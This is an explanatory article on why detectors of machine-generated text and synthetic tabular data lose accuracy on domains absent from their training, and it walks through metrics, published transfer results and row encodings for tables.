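# Domain shift in synthetic-data detectors: why accuracy collapses on text and tables from a new domain

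## What does a synthetic-data detector do, and what counts as a new domain?

A synthetic-data detector is a binary classifier that decides whether an item is real, meaning it came from a person or a measurement, or synthetic, meaning it came from a generative model. The item may be a text, such as an essay or a product review, or one row of a table, such as a customer's record in a bank's database. The detector gives each item a score, usually between 0 and 1, and labels it synthetic if the score exceeds a chosen decision threshold and real otherwise.

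The best detectors are nearly perfect on the kind of data they were trained on but can be close to useless on other data. In *Explaining Generalization of AI-Generated Text Detectors Through Linguistic Analysis*, Xia, Stańczak and Roth (2026) trained detectors on scientific abstracts. These detectors made almost no mistakes on other abstracts, but their accuracy on news articles fell as low as 57%. A domain is a kind of source data with its own subject and style, so abstracts and news articles are different domains.

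### Detectors of text

A supervised detector learns from labelled examples. Training usually starts with an encoder, a neural network that has already learned general patterns of language from a very large body of text. RoBERTa, with about 125 million parameters, is a common choice. Baidya, Baidya and Chawla (2026), in *Detecting the Machine*, attached a small two-way output layer to RoBERTa and trained the whole network in a single pass through 36,968 answers to questions, half written by people and half by ChatGPT. The detector's score is the probability that the output layer assigns to the machine-written class.

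A detector learns to tell real data from synthetic data using its training examples, so researchers first try to remove giveaways from them. Xia and colleagues deleted headings, bullet points and stock openings such as "Certainly!" from the machine texts. Baidya and colleagues matched each human answer with a machine answer within 20% of its length, because machine answers tend to be longer and a detector could otherwise learn to rely almost entirely on length.

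A zero-shot detector skips this training. It passes the text through an existing language model, which gives each token (a word or piece of a word) a probability in light of the tokens before it, and it turns those probabilities into a score. The simplest such score is perplexity. If a text has $T$ tokens and the model gives them the probabilities $p_1$ to $p_T$, then

$$\text{perplexity}=\left(p_1\,p_2\cdots p_T\right)^{-1/T}.$$

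A perplexity of 11 means the model was, on average, as uncertain as if it were choosing among 11 equally likely tokens. Baidya and colleagues used GPT-2 Small, an old and tiny language model, and found a median perplexity of 11.35 for ChatGPT's answers and 44.31 for human ones. Low perplexity is therefore evidence that a machine wrote the text. DetectGPT, a later method, compares the probability of a text with that of slightly altered versions, since machine text tends to be more probable than its close variants.

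The name "zero-shot" is slightly misleading. Qing, Wu and colleagues (2026) point out in *C-ReD* that these methods typically still use labelled data for calibration, to decide which scores should count as synthetic.

### Synthetic tables and the models that make them

In *Modeling Tabular Data using Conditional GAN*, Xu, Cuesta-Infante and colleagues (2019) define the generation of a synthetic table as training a synthesizer on a real table, then drawing new rows from the synthesizer independently to fill a second table. They treat each real row as one draw from an unknown joint distribution over all the columns, which the synthesizer has to approximate. This is difficult when columns have uneven distributions. Of the 123 numerical columns they examined, 57 had several separate peaks, and in 636 of 1,048 categorical columns one category filled more than 90% of the rows. A generator is likely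 to make errors on columns like these, and a detector may be able to use those errors to recognize synthetic data.

The studies of table detectors use four generators. TVAE, from a paper by Xu and colleagues, is a variational autoencoder, in which one network compresses each row into a short random code and another learns to turn such codes back into plausible rows. CTGAN, from the same paper, trains a generator against a critic network that learns to separate generated rows from real ones, and it trains on rare categories more often than random sampling would. TabDDPM, a diffusion model that a Yandex team presented in *TabDDPM* (2022), learns to remove noise from rows step by step. *Usefulness of Quantile-Aware Diffusion Modeling for Highly Imbalanced Tabular Data* (2026) explains that this noise is Gaussian for numbers and consists of random switches of value for categories. TabSyn is also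 a diffusion model, but it works on the compressed codes of a variational autoencoder instead of on the rows.

In *Synthetic Tabular Data Detection In the Wild*, Kindji, Fromont and colleagues (2025) ran all four generators on 14 public tables, producing 56 synthetic tables. Their detectors classify one row at a time. To handle tables with different columns, most of the detectors first turn each row into a string of column names and values, such as "Name: Abalone, Size: 4177". In a follow-up, *Robust Detection of Synthetic Tabular Data under Schema Variability* (2025), they gave every table as many synthetic rows as real ones, with a quarter of the synthetic rows coming from each generator.

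### Scoring a detector

Suppose a detector gives these scores to ten texts, five of each kind:

| Truth | Scores |
|---|---|
| Synthetic | 0.95, 0.90, 0.80, 0.60, 0.40 |
| Real | 0.70, 0.30, 0.20, 0.10, 0.05 |

At a decision threshold of 0.5, the detector labels five texts as synthetic. Four of them are, and the fifth is the real text that scored 0.70. Recall, the share of synthetic items it detects, is 4/5, or 0.8. The false positive rate, the share of real items it wrongly labels as synthetic, is 1/5, or 0.2. Accuracy, the share of all items it labels correctly, is 8/10, or 0.8. These numbers depend on the threshold. Raising it to 0.75 lowers the false positive rate to zero and recall to 0.6, while accuracy happens to stay at 0.8.

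AUC, which many papers call AUROC, doesn't require a threshold. It is the probability that a random synthetic item scores higher than a random real one. Pairing each synthetic text with each real one gives 25 pairs, and the synthetic text scores higher in 23 of them. The exceptions are the synthetic texts at 0.60 and 0.40 paired with the real text at 0.70. The AUC is therefore 23/25, or 0.92. An AUC of 0.5 is chance, because scores unrelated to whether an item is synthetic would rank the synthetic item higher half the time.

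On balanced data, an accuracy of 0.5 can come from worthless scores or from good scores with the threshold in the wrong place. For example, halving each of the ten scores and adding 0.5 keeps the texts in the same order, so the AUC is still 0.92. But every score now lies above the 0.5 threshold, so the detector calls all ten texts synthetic. Recall and the false positive rate are both 1.0, and accuracy is 0.5.

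A detector that does no better than chance can still have a respectable F1 score, which combines recall with precision (the share of items called synthetic that really are). In the *In the Wild* experiments, Kindji and colleagues tested a tree-based classifier, XGBoost, on tables absent from its training. In one configuration it called every row synthetic. Its accuracy and AUC were both 0.50, so changing the threshold would not have helped, but its F1 score was 0.67, the highest in that comparison.

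An AUC below 0.5 means that real items tend to score higher than synthetic ones. Subtracting each of the ten scores from 1, for example, gives an AUC of 0.08. In practice, Qing and colleagues got an AUC of 0.37 when they ran an older RoBERTa detector, trained on the output of early GPT models, on Chinese news. The same reversal can occur with perplexity. On the ChatGPT answers of Baidya and colleagues, perplexity under GPT-2 Small gives an AUC of 0.91 if low perplexity is treated as the sign of machine text, but about 0.09 if high perplexity is. Reversing the scores fixes the problem, but it takes some labelled examples to discover that they need reversing.

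### The same-table test

Statisticians have a version of this task that involves no new domain at all. Lopez-Paz and Oquab (2016), in *Revisiting Classifier Two-Sample Tests*, use a classifier to ask whether two samples come from the same distribution. Applied to a table, the classifier two-sample test goes as follows:

1. Label the real rows 0 and an equal number of synthetic rows 1.
2. Shuffle them and split them into a training part and a test part.
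3. Train a classifier on the training part.
4. Measure its accuracy on the test part.
5. Compute how likely that accuracy would be if the real and synthetic rows followed the same distribution.

If the distributions are identical, a classifier can do no better than guessing, so its accuracy varies around 0.5 with a standard deviation of $1/(2\sqrt{n})$, where $n$ is the number of test rows. With 1,000 rows the standard deviation is 0.016, so an accuracy of 0.55 is strong evidence of a difference. With ten rows it is 0.16, so the accuracy of 0.8 in the worked example is only weak evidence, because random guessing gets eight or more out of ten right about one time in 18.

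People who build generators use the same-table test to grade them, and they want an AUC near 0.5. That result shows only that this particular classifier found no difference. In an earlier benchmark that Kindji and colleagues cite, XGBoost reached a median AUC of just 0.63 on TabSyn rows in the same-table test. When Kindji and colleagues pooled all 14 tables, several of their own detectors passed 0.85 on TabSyn. The set-ups differ in more than the classifier, so the comparison is loose, but TabSyn rows are clearly easier to detect than the 0.63 suggests.

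### What can change between training and use

Domain shift is a change in the source data, as when a detector trained on film reviews is applied to news articles. Generator shift is a change in the model that produced the synthetic items, as when a detector trained on ChatGPT's answers is applied to Llama's. In practice, the two usually occur together, so researchers have to separate their effects to explain a loss of accuracy.

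Qing and colleagues trained a detector on one domain and tested it on five, using the same language model to write all the synthetic texts. Xia and colleagues changed one factor at a time across four domains, seven language models and six prompt styles. *A Systematic Analysis of Linguistic Features in AI-Generated English Text Detection* (2026) reports results on unseen text domains separately from results on 70 held-out pairs of text domain and generator family.

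Some "cross-domain" tests also change the generator, which makes their results harder to interpret. Baidya and colleagues train on HC3, a set of answers by people and ChatGPT, and test on ELI5, where the machine answers come from Mistral-7B. The generator is entirely different, but much of the subject matter is similar, because 16,153 of HC3's 23,363 question pairs carry the tag reddit_eli5 and ELI5 comes from the Reddit forum of that name. A drop in accuracy between these sets may therefore be due more to the new generator than to the new domain.

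Tables can change in a way that text cannot, because their columns can differ. Kindji and colleagues illustrate this with Adult, a public table of demographic records. Training on Adult's rows for one gender and testing on its rows for the other is a shift within one table, so the columns stay the same. Training on Adult and testing on Insurance is a cross-table shift. Insurance has 7 columns to Adult's 15, and most of its columns record things that Adult does not. *Cross-table Synthetic Tabular Data Detection* (Kindji, Rojas Barahona and colleagues, 2024) adds a "full shift", in which both the tables and the generators are new, but its experiments cover only cross-table shift.

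Cross-domain table shift is harder still, because the new tables also come from another subject area. For this test, the *Schema Variability* study by Kindji and colleagues sorts the 14 tables into Social, Finance and Science. The sorting is a judgement call. HELOC, a table about home-equity credit, goes under Social, while Diamonds goes under Finance. Tables in the same group may therefore have little in common, and moving to another group does not always change the subject much.

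### Reading a transfer matrix

Studies of transfer usually report a matrix with one row for each training domain and one column for each test domain. Here is one with invented AUCs:

| Trained on | Tested on abstracts | Tested on news | Tested on reviews |
|---|---|---|---|
| Abstracts | 0.99 | 0.60 | 0.70 |
| News | 0.85 | 0.98 | 0.90 |
| Reviews | 0.80 | 0.95 | 0.99 |

The diagonal holds the scores where the source and target domains are the same. Each row shows one detector's scores across domains, and the detector trained on abstracts transfers poorly. Each column compares different detectors on the same test, a check that people tend to skip. The news column contains 0.98 and 0.95, so news is not a difficult target in itself, and the 0.60 must come from training on abstracts. Transfer can also be asymmetric, and here the score drops far less from news to abstracts than from abstracts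 to news.

Published matrices have to be read with some care. Xia and colleagues report accuracy, which a badly placed threshold can lower, while Qing and colleagues report AUC, which doesn't depend on a threshold. Xia and colleagues also trained 168 detectors per encoder, one for every combination of prompt, language model and domain, and their summary matrix averages over the seven language models. The cross-domain table matrix in the *Schema Variability* study leaves its diagonal blank, so it shows how well the detectors did on tables from other domains but not how much their performance dropped.

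### Who needs a detector that transfers

Most people who would use a detector would apply it to data from outside its source domain. Xia and colleagues name education, media and content moderation as areas where detection matters. For tables, Kindji and colleagues worry about fabricated scientific results and concealed fraud, so journals and auditors are the natural users.

These users rarely have labelled data of their own. A teacher with a pile of essays does not know which ones a machine wrote. The teacher could collect essays from before chatbots and have a chatbot write matching ones, but would have to guess which model the students use and how they prompt it. An auditor is worse off, because training a detector on the suspect table would take rows from it that are known to be real, and an auditor who had enough of those would hardly need the detector. So both end up with a detector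 that somebody else trained on other people's data.

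## How much accuracy do text detectors lose in a new domain?

The loss ranges from two or three points to more than forty, depending on the two domains and the kind of detector. It showed up in the first large benchmarks of chatbot text. For *M4*, Wang, Mansurov and colleagues (2023) collected human writing from five English sources: Wikipedia, WikiHow guides, answers on Reddit's ELI5 forum, arXiv abstracts, and peer reviews of scientific papers. They then had language models write matching texts. For each pairing of source and model, a detector usually had 2,000 human and 2,000 machine texts for training, and 500 of each for testing.

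When fine-tuned and tested on the same domain, RoBERTa detected ChatGPT's output with 100% accuracy on arXiv abstracts, 99.7% on both Wikipedia and WikiHow, and 98.0% on peer reviews. But when Wang and colleagues trained RoBERTa on Wikipedia and tested it on Reddit, it did little better than guessing, even though davinci-003 (a GPT-3.5 model) wrote the machine texts in both. The Reddit texts were still detectable, since ELECTRA, an encoder pre-trained to spot words that a small model has swapped into a text, reached 87.9% on Reddit after training on the same Wikipedia data.

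A detector that is far more accurate than people in its training domain can be less accurate than they are in a new one. Six annotators with a background in language technology labelled 100 Reddit texts, half of them written by ChatGPT, and got 77% right. Four of them also labelled 100 arXiv abstracts and got 72% right. A detector trained on the matching domain scored 99.6% on the Reddit texts and 100% on the abstracts. The comparison is rough because the annotators saw ChatGPT's texts, while RoBERTa's worst result was on texts from davinci-003, which Wang and colleagues found harder to detect.

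### The gap with newer language models

More recent results still include losses similar in size to those in M4, whose models are long out of date.

Xia and colleagues took 12,000 human texts, 3,000 from each of four domains (scientific abstracts, CNN and Daily Mail news, Amazon reviews, and answers to questions). Seven open-weight models, including Llama 3.3 70B, Qwen2.5 in three sizes and a DeepSeek-R1 distillation, each wrote a counterpart to every text under each of six prompts, producing 504,000 machine texts. Each detector trained on only 1,500 human texts from one domain and the counterparts that one model wrote under one prompt.

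For the cross-domain test, Xia and colleagues kept the model and the prompt fixed and changed only the domain. When tested on the domain they were trained on, their RoBERTa detectors had an average accuracy over the seven models of 98.7% on abstracts, 99.6% on news, 99.5% on reviews and 93.3% on answers. Accuracy fell to 57% when detectors trained on abstracts were tested on news, which is only 7 points above chance because the test sets are balanced. Detectors trained on reviews or answers did better on news.

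Text length complicates the comparison, because the abstracts and news articles in this study have at least 1,000 characters, while reviews can be as short as 350. Moving a detector between reviews and either of the other two therefore changes the length of the texts as well as their style. Length can't explain the worst result, since abstracts and news had the same minimum.

Yang, Luo and colleagues (2026) controlled length more tightly and used much newer models in *C-HAT-Bench*, a Chinese benchmark. It has 1,000 human texts from each of five domains: news, criminal case documents, answers from the question site Zhihu, encyclopedia articles and modern literature. The average length in each domain is between 1,224 and 1,296 characters. Six models, including GPT-5.5, Gemini 3.5 Flash and DeepSeek V4 Pro, produced about 240,000 variants of these texts. In some, the model wrote everything after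 a short human opening. In others, it filled in gaps, polished the wording or rewrote the text.

Yang and colleagues fine-tuned AIGC-detector-zhv2, a Chinese RoBERTa that already had some training as a detector, on one domain at a time and tested each version on all five domains. The version trained on news averaged 87.45% on the other four domains, ranging from 86.1% to 88.6%. The version trained on Zhihu answers averaged 79.9% and dropped to 61.8% on law.

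These figures look milder than the 57% of Xia and colleagues, but they come from a more generous test. For every combination of training and test domain, Yang and colleagues chose the decision threshold that worked best on the labelled test texts themselves. Their criterion was Youden's J, which is recall minus the false positive rate:

$$J=\text{recall}-\text{false positive rate}.$$

If the two classes are equal in size, accuracy is the average of recall and the share of real items that the detector leaves alone, so

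$$\text{accuracy}=\frac{\text{recall}+(1-\text{false positive rate})}{2}=\frac{1+J}{2}.$$

The threshold with the highest J therefore also has the highest accuracy. In the ten-text example from the previous section, a threshold of 0.5 gives a J of 0.6 and an accuracy of 0.8. Lowering the threshold to 0.35 catches the last synthetic text without flagging another real one, which raises J to 0.8 and accuracy to 0.9. But nobody could know to pick 0.35 without the labels, which most users lack.

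The results of Yang and colleagues are thus close to the best accuracy a user could get by finding the ideal threshold for the new domain. They don't measure how much lower accuracy would be with a fixed threshold. Even the best accuracy is low for the worst pair, at 61.8%, which corresponds to a J of about 0.24, again assuming balanced classes. A detector that caught 60% of the machine-involved legal texts would therefore also flag at least 36% of the human ones.

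The detector's earlier training on Chinese machine text may have made it transfer better than a detector without that training would. But the synthetic class seems to include texts in which the model replaced as little as 15% of the characters. Those are hard to catch in any domain, so the change of domain probably doesn't explain all of the missing accuracy.

### Different kinds of detector, different losses

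M4 suggested that detectors with similar scores in their training domain can perform very differently in a new one. Baidya and colleagues tested this more broadly. They trained each detector on HC3 and tested it on both HC3 and ELI5, then trained it on ELI5 and tested it on both again.

Five of their detectors are fine-tuned encoders. The 1D-CNN is a small network with under 5 million parameters that looks for distinctive runs of two to five tokens. The rest use measurements of the text instead of the text itself. One set has 22 simple features, such as average sentence length and comma density. A larger set has more than 60, adding readability scores, stock phrases like "it is worth noting", and how much perplexity varies from sentence to sentence. The table gives AUCs, with the loss in points (hundredths of AUC) computed from the unrounded values.

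| Detector | HC3 to HC3 | HC3 to ELI5 | Loss | ELI5 to ELI5 | ELI5 to HC3 | Loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| RoBERTa | 0.999 | 0.974 | 2.5 | 1.000 | 0.966 | 3.4 |
| ELECTRA | 0.997 | 0.960 | 3.8 | 0.998 | 0.932 | 6.6 |
| DistilBERT | 0.997 | 0.958 | 3.9 | 0.998 | 0.931 | 6.7 |
| BERT | 0.995 | 0.949 | 4.6 | 0.994 | 0.908 | 8.6 |
| DeBERTa-v3 | 0.991 | 0.876 | 11.5 | 0.953 | 0.889 | 6.4 |
| 1D-CNN | 1.000 | 0.830 | 16.9 | 0.998 | 0.843 | 15.5 |
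| XGBoost, 60+ features | 1.000 | 0.863 | 13.6 | 0.997 | 0.904 | 9.3 |
| Logistic regression, 60+ features | 0.972 | 0.673 | 29.9 | 0.945 | 0.735 | 21.0 |
| Random forest, 22 features | 0.977 | 0.783 | 19.4 | 0.962 | 0.634 | 32.8 |
| Support vector machine, 22 features | 0.799 | 0.693 | 10.6 | 0.792 | 0.599 | 19.3 |

Baidya and colleagues summarise the losses as 5 to 30 points, but their own results run from 2.5 to 33.

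RoBERTa, the 1D-CNN and XGBoost have practically identical AUCs when trained and tested on HC3 (0.9994, 0.9995 and 0.9996). On ELI5, their AUCs fall by 2.5, 17 and 14 points respectively. The HC3 scores alone would have given no reason to prefer RoBERTa, although it loses the least on ELI5.

A small drop in AUC near the top of the scale can also mean a large increase in ranking errors. RoBERTa's AUC of 0.9994 means that it ranks a real text as more likely to be synthetic than a synthetic text in about 0.06% of pairs. At 0.9741, a drop of about 2.5 points, it does so in 2.6% of pairs, more than forty times as often. This is a serious change for a detector that has to keep false accusations rare.

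RoBERTa transferred best between HC3 and ELI5 but did badly on M4's test of transfer from Wikipedia to Reddit. The results are compatible because HC3 and ELI5 overlap so much in subject matter. A small loss between two similar domains is weak evidence of how much a detector would lose on a distant one.

### Separating the domain from the generator

Because HC3's machine answers come from ChatGPT and ELI5's from Mistral-7B, the table doesn't show how much of each loss comes from the domain. In a further experiment in the same study, five open models whose output was not in the detectors' training data each answered 200 questions from each corpus, and the HC3-trained encoders scored the answers. Comparing one model's answers to HC3 questions with its answers to ELI5 questions holds the generator fixed, which better isolates the effect of the domain.

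- BERT barely noticed the change. Its AUC went from 0.960 to 0.952 on TinyLlama's answers, from 0.917 to 0.876 on those of Qwen2.5-1.5B, and from 0.969 to 0.973 on those of Llama 2 13B.
- RoBERTa scored between 0.976 and 0.993 on HC3 questions whichever model answered, so a new generator alone cost it at most 2 or 3 points. On ELI5 questions it fell to 0.858 for Qwen2.5-1.5B, at least 12 points lower than for the same model on HC3.
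- DeBERTa went from 0.923 on Qwen2.5-1.5B's HC3 answers to somewhere between 0.50 and 0.61 on ELI5, for all five models.

Baidya and colleagues conclude that domain shift is the main bottleneck. This seems right for DeBERTa and RoBERTa but not for BERT, at least between corpora this similar, because the unfamiliar generator hurt BERT's performance at least as much as the unfamiliar questions did. DeBERTa's collapse is also somewhat suspicious. The same detector had an AUC of 0.876 on Mistral's ELI5 answers, and it is odd that it fell to chance on five other models at once.

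Xia and colleagues used a cleaner design, changing one factor at a time. A new prompt lowered accuracy most, to between 80% and 89%, when only the training text or only the test text came from a prompt with three human examples. A new generator was mostly harmless, but detectors trained on Qwen's or Solar's output did poorly on Llama's. A new domain produced the largest gap, including the 57%.

In the best-controlled comparison, the domain matters more than the other two, but M4 contains a counterexample. When Wang and colleagues kept the domain fixed and varied the generator, RoBERTa averaged 95.9% on arXiv and 99.4% on Wikipedia, while ELECTRA averaged only 72.5% and 76.6%. RoBERTa handled new generators well but failed on some new domains, and ELECTRA did the reverse. A benchmark that tests only one kind of shift would therefore rank these two detectors in the wrong order for the other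 kind.

### Ready-made detectors

A zero-shot detector has no source domain from which to measure a loss, but its accuracy still varies between domains. The variation is tiny on the two corpora in Baidya and colleagues' study, where perplexity under GPT-2 Small has an AUC of 0.91 on both ELI5 and HC3, but these corpora cover similar domains.

Yang and colleagues ran ten zero-shot detectors on their five Chinese domains and averaged the results over fully and partly machine-written texts. The simplest detector, which scores a text by the average log-probability of its tokens, had an AUC of 0.891 on law and 0.575 on literature. SpecDetect, which measures how strongly those log-probabilities fluctuate along the text, was the best on law at 0.958 but fell to 0.675 on literature. The domains ranked in roughly the same order for most of the ten, with law the easiest, as might be expected since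 they all use a language model's token probabilities. Binoculars, which compares the perplexities of two language models, was an exception, with a higher AUC on literature (0.809) than on news (0.662).

Seven supervised detectors that other groups had trained and released were less predictable than the zero-shot detectors. BLOOMZ-3B had an AUC of 0.894 on news but 0.594 on literature, while Longformer did best on literature, with an AUC of only 0.698. The supervised detectors also differed more from one another within a domain (an average interquartile range of 0.31, against 0.18 for the zero-shot group). Supervised detectors inherit biases from their training data, and users who download one often can't find out what that data was.

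Wang and colleagues tested the commercial detector GPTZero on M4 without adapting it. On texts by ChatGPT, its recall was 87.2% for Wikipedia articles and 86.4% for Reddit answers, but 70.8% for peer reviews, 49.4% for WikiHow guides and 26.2% for arXiv abstracts. The researchers suspect that GPTZero's makers trained it on domains like Wikipedia and Reddit, which would fit the pattern, but nobody outside the company can check because it publishes little about the training data.

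In a transfer experiment, then, a drop after moving to literature may come from the difficulty of literature and not from the source domain.

### Transfer is directional

A detector trained on domain A and tested on domain B can lose far more or far less accuracy than one trained on B and tested on A. The distance between the domains is the same in both directions, so it can't fully explain the loss.

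M4 includes a clean example, in which Wang and colleagues trained XLM-R, a multilingual version of RoBERTa, on one language and tested it on others. Three of the data sets consist of news, with machine texts written by ChatGPT. The table gives accuracy in percent.

| Trained on news in | Tested on Bulgarian | Tested on Indonesian | Tested on Urdu |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bulgarian | 96.9 | 92.6 | 64.9 |
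| Indonesian | 67.6 | 98.4 | 50.6 |
| Urdu | 50.3 | 50.1 | 99.9 |

The detector trained on Bulgarian lost 4 points of accuracy on Indonesian, while the one trained on Indonesian lost 31 points on Bulgarian. Both tests kept the genre and generator the same, although a change of language is a more drastic shift than most changes of domain. The Urdu detector had the best score on its own language but was useless everywhere else, including on the study's four other language sets, where it scored between 50.0% and 51.0%.

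Wang and colleagues found that, among English domains, detectors trained on Reddit usually did best on the other domains, and those trained on Wikipedia often did well too. Detectors trained on abstracts or peer reviews did worst, which Wang and colleagues attributed to the very specific style of academic writing. Xia and colleagues, using newer models and different human texts, also found that detectors trained on abstracts did poorly on other domains. The poor performance of detectors trained on academic writing is the most consistent finding in the literature so far, and it is awkward because people most want to use detectors on academic writing.

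The domains that are easiest to detect are not always the best to train on. In M4, peer reviews were the easiest domain to detect and among the worst to train on. Literature showed the opposite pattern in the Chinese benchmark. Detectors trained on the other domains averaged only 78.24% on literature, the lowest of the five targets, but the detector trained on literature averaged 85.43% on the others, not far behind the one trained on news. Yang and colleagues suggest that the variety of literary writing obscures the cues detectors learn elsewhere, and that training on such variety forces a detector to find broader cues. They did not test this explanation, but M4's results are consistent with it. Reddit, the best training domain in M4, was the only domain on which RoBERTa got its best ChatGPT result after training on a different domain. In the data of Xia and colleagues, answers were the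 hardest domain to learn, with 93.3% accuracy when detectors were trained and tested on them, compared with 98.7% for abstracts. Yet detectors trained on answers transferred to news better than those trained on abstracts.

Accuracy of 99.9% in the training domain may be a warning sign, because the detector could have learned an easy cue that exists only in that domain.

The sources disagree about question answering. Xia and colleagues found that detectors trained on answers transfer fairly well to news, but in Yang and colleagues' Chinese tests, training on answers gave the weakest transfer they single out. Most of that weakness comes from legal documents. If the average over four domains is 79.9% and law contributes 61.8%, the other three (news, encyclopedia articles and literature) must average about 86%, which is close to the result for news-trained detectors. Law isn't a hard target in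 itself, since ready-made detectors did better on it than on the other four domains, so the problem lies in the combination of training on answers and testing on law. Casual answers on Zhihu may teach a detector to treat formal prose as a sign of machine writing, which would make it flag human-written judgments, but Yang and colleagues don't report which kind of error it made.

Which direction of transfer causes the larger loss can also depend on the detector. In Baidya and colleagues' experiments, four of the five encoders lost more going from ELI5 to HC3 than from HC3 to ELI5, and the random forest on 22 features lost much more (33 points against 19). DeBERTa, XGBoost and the logistic regression lost more in the other direction. These detectors all had the same training and test texts, so which corpus is the better source depends on what a given detector learns from it.

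Yang and colleagues repeated their domain experiment with IMBD, a detector that works quite differently from a fine-tuned RoBERTa. It first learns to prefer machine-like style and then measures how well a text matches it. News was again the best source and literature the hardest target. So some of the asymmetry does seem to come from the domains themselves, and the extremes of the ranking are probably more reliable than the middle.

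A single cross-domain number, such as an average over all pairs, is therefore almost useless for choosing a detector. Five domains give 20 possible moves from one domain to another, and the average may hide poor accuracy on the one that matters. The detector trained on Zhihu answers, for example, has a respectable average but would do very badly on legal text.

### Domains that nobody has tested

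These losses all occur on domains that were absent from training. Most of the loss disappears when a detector is trained on every domain it will be tested on. Wang and colleagues trained one XLM-R detector on ChatGPT texts from all seven of their languages, including all five English domains. It scored above 95% on six of the seven test sets and 83.4% on Bulgarian, where a detector trained on Bulgarian alone scored 96.9%. The organisers of a 2025 shared task built on RAID, a large benchmark of machine-generated text, likewise let entrants train on every domain in the test. High scores under these conditions show that one detector can cover many domains at once, but they don't measure its accuracy on a domain absent from training.

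There is little evidence for some domains of obvious interest, such as finance. HC3 has 3,933 pairs of answers to finance questions, but Baidya and colleagues pool them with the rest of the corpus. Yang and colleagues include finance articles in their Chinese news texts, but they don't report a separate score for them either. Someone who wants to check analysts' reports or company statements has to extrapolate from general news, which is uncertain given that detectors trained on abstracts got 57% on news.

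The transfer experiments also don't include social media posts. The closest texts are forum answers, such as M4's Reddit answers or the Zhihu answers, and those are long. M4 has a minimum of 1,000 characters for English texts, and the Zhihu answers average more than 1,200. A multilingual benchmark called MultiSocial does cover social media, and Xia and colleagues cite it among the benchmarks on which trained classifiers do better than statistical detectors. But a classifier can do better than a statistical detector and still lose a lot of accuracy when it was trained on another domain.

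Social media posts are usually much shorter than articles, and short texts are harder to classify even within the same domain. When Wang and colleagues cut arXiv abstracts by people and ChatGPT to their first 125 characters for both training and testing, accuracy fell from 99.0% to 94.5%. A detector trained on full-length articles and applied to posts would face both a new domain and texts shorter than those it was trained on.

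## Can a detector of synthetic tables work on tables it has never seen?

Detectors of synthetic tables so far work only weakly on tables they have never seen. The best detector in the published studies ranks a synthetic row above a real one about two times in three when the rows come from tables absent from its training. When those tables also come from another subject area, it does no better than chance. Most text detectors are nearly perfect in their own domain, so their scores have further to fall in a new one. Table detectors start much lower. In the mixed-generator tests below, none gets an AUC above 0.77 even on tables it was trained on.

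### Why a new table is harder than a new kind of text

A detector trained on abstracts can process a news article without any changes, though it may misclassify it, because both are sequences of tokens from the same vocabulary. A new table may not fit a detector's input, because tables differ in the number and type of their columns. Among the 14 public tables that Kindji and colleagues use, Insurance has 7 columns and MiniBooNE, a table of particle-physics measurements, has 51. Bank Marketing has ten categorical columns and House 16H has none.

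Ordinary table classifiers can't handle tables whose columns differ from those they were trained on. XGBoost, for example, learns rules about particular columns, such as "column 3 is above 40 and column 7 is below 2". If column 3 is a person's age in the training table and the price of a diamond in the new one, the rule is meaningless there. If the new table has only five columns, the rule can't run.

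Such rules work very well when the columns stay the same. Zein and Urvoy, in *Tabular Data Generation*, found that XGBoost could separate synthetic rows from fresh real ones almost perfectly on several single tables. The generators did worst on numerical columns with awkward distributions and on columns that mix continuous and discrete values. But learning a generator's errors in one column helps a detector little on a table without that column.

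A detector "in the wild" has to deal with tables that may share no columns with its training data, which makes it hard to reuse an existing neural network for tables. Kindji, Fromont and colleagues (2025), in *Datum-wise Transformer for Synthetic Tabular Data Detection in the Wild*, compared 15 networks pre-trained on large collections of tables and found that 14 are designed to be used on one table at a time, with fixed columns, after pre-training. The exception, TransTab, can handle several tables if their columns overlap, as when a hospital adds fields to its patient records.

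### Three ways to encode a row

The first step is therefore to convert any row into a form that one detector can accept. Kindji and colleagues illustrate their method with a made-up table of students, in which one row has the name Comlan, the major Biology and a grade point average (GPA) of 3.2. Here is that row in each of their main encodings.

**Shuffled text.** This encoding writes the column names and values in one line, in random order, for example:

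`Major:Biology,GPA:3.2,Name:Comlan`

The detector reads this line one character at a time. The random order is meant to stop it from relying on a column's position. The 15 columns of the Adult dataset can be ordered in about 1.3 trillion ways, so a detector will almost never get the same order twice. Kindji and colleagues call this encoding "flat text".

**Character trigrams.** This encoding counts every run of three characters in the same line. The part `GPA:3.2` gives "GPA", "PA:", "A:3", ":3." and "3.2", and the whole 33-character line gives 31 trigrams. The detector gets the counts but not the order. Another version uses runs of three words, such as "Biology GPA 3.2".

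**Normalised columns with padding.** This encoding drops the column names and treats numbers and categories separately. It replaces each number with its position in the ranking of that column's values. If 3.2 is higher than 60% of the GPAs in the table, it becomes 0.60. Each category becomes an integer, so Biology might become 2 and Comlan 17. The numbers then go into one block and the categories into another, and padding fills up the empty places:

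| Block | Slot 1 | Slot 2 | Slot 3 | Further slots |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Numbers | 0.60 | padding | padding | padding |
| Categories | 17 | 2 | padding | padding |

With room for 50 numbers and 10 categories, the largest counts among the 14 tables, this row would fill three of the 60 slots.

Padding handles different numbers of columns, and the two blocks handle different types, but neither encodes what a column means. The first number is a GPA in this table but could be a house price in the next, where category 2 could mean "divorced" instead of Biology. The text encodings at least keep the column's name next to its value, although that only helps if the detector has learned something about that name or similar ones.

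The text encodings also keep how a number is written. A detector that reads characters gets quite different inputs for 14.96 and 14.9600003, although their ranks in a column are likely to be almost the same. This may matter because generators can produce a number of the right size in the wrong format.

### What happens when whole tables are held out

In the *In the Wild* study, Kindji and colleagues combined these encodings with logistic regression, XGBoost and a small transformer trained from scratch. They first trained and tested each detector on rows from all 14 tables. Then they divided the tables into three groups, trained on two and tested on the third, and repeated this until every table had been in the test set once. A detector tested on King, for example, was not trained on any rows from King.

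The same four generators produced the synthetic rows for training and testing, so only the tables changed. Kindji and colleagues had tuned the generators heavily for each table. They also trained each generator on the whole real table, including rows later used to test the detector. The usual same-table test withholds those rows from the generator. Including them makes detection harder, but the test is more realistic because a forger would have no reason to leave out any data.

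The table gives the AUC for each detector on the mixture of all four generators.

| Classifier | Encoding | Familiar tables | Unseen tables |
|---|---|---|---|
| Logistic regression | Character trigrams | 0.64 | 0.60 |
| Logistic regression | Word trigrams | 0.57 | 0.50 |
| Logistic regression | Normalised columns | 0.52 | 0.50 |
| Logistic regression | Flat text | 0.63 | 0.52 |
| XGBoost | Character trigrams | 0.50 | 0.49 |
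| XGBoost | Word trigrams | 0.51 | 0.50 |
| XGBoost | Normalised columns | 0.66 | 0.51 |
| XGBoost | Flat text | 0.73 | 0.49 |
| Transformer | Normalised columns | 0.77 | 0.51 |
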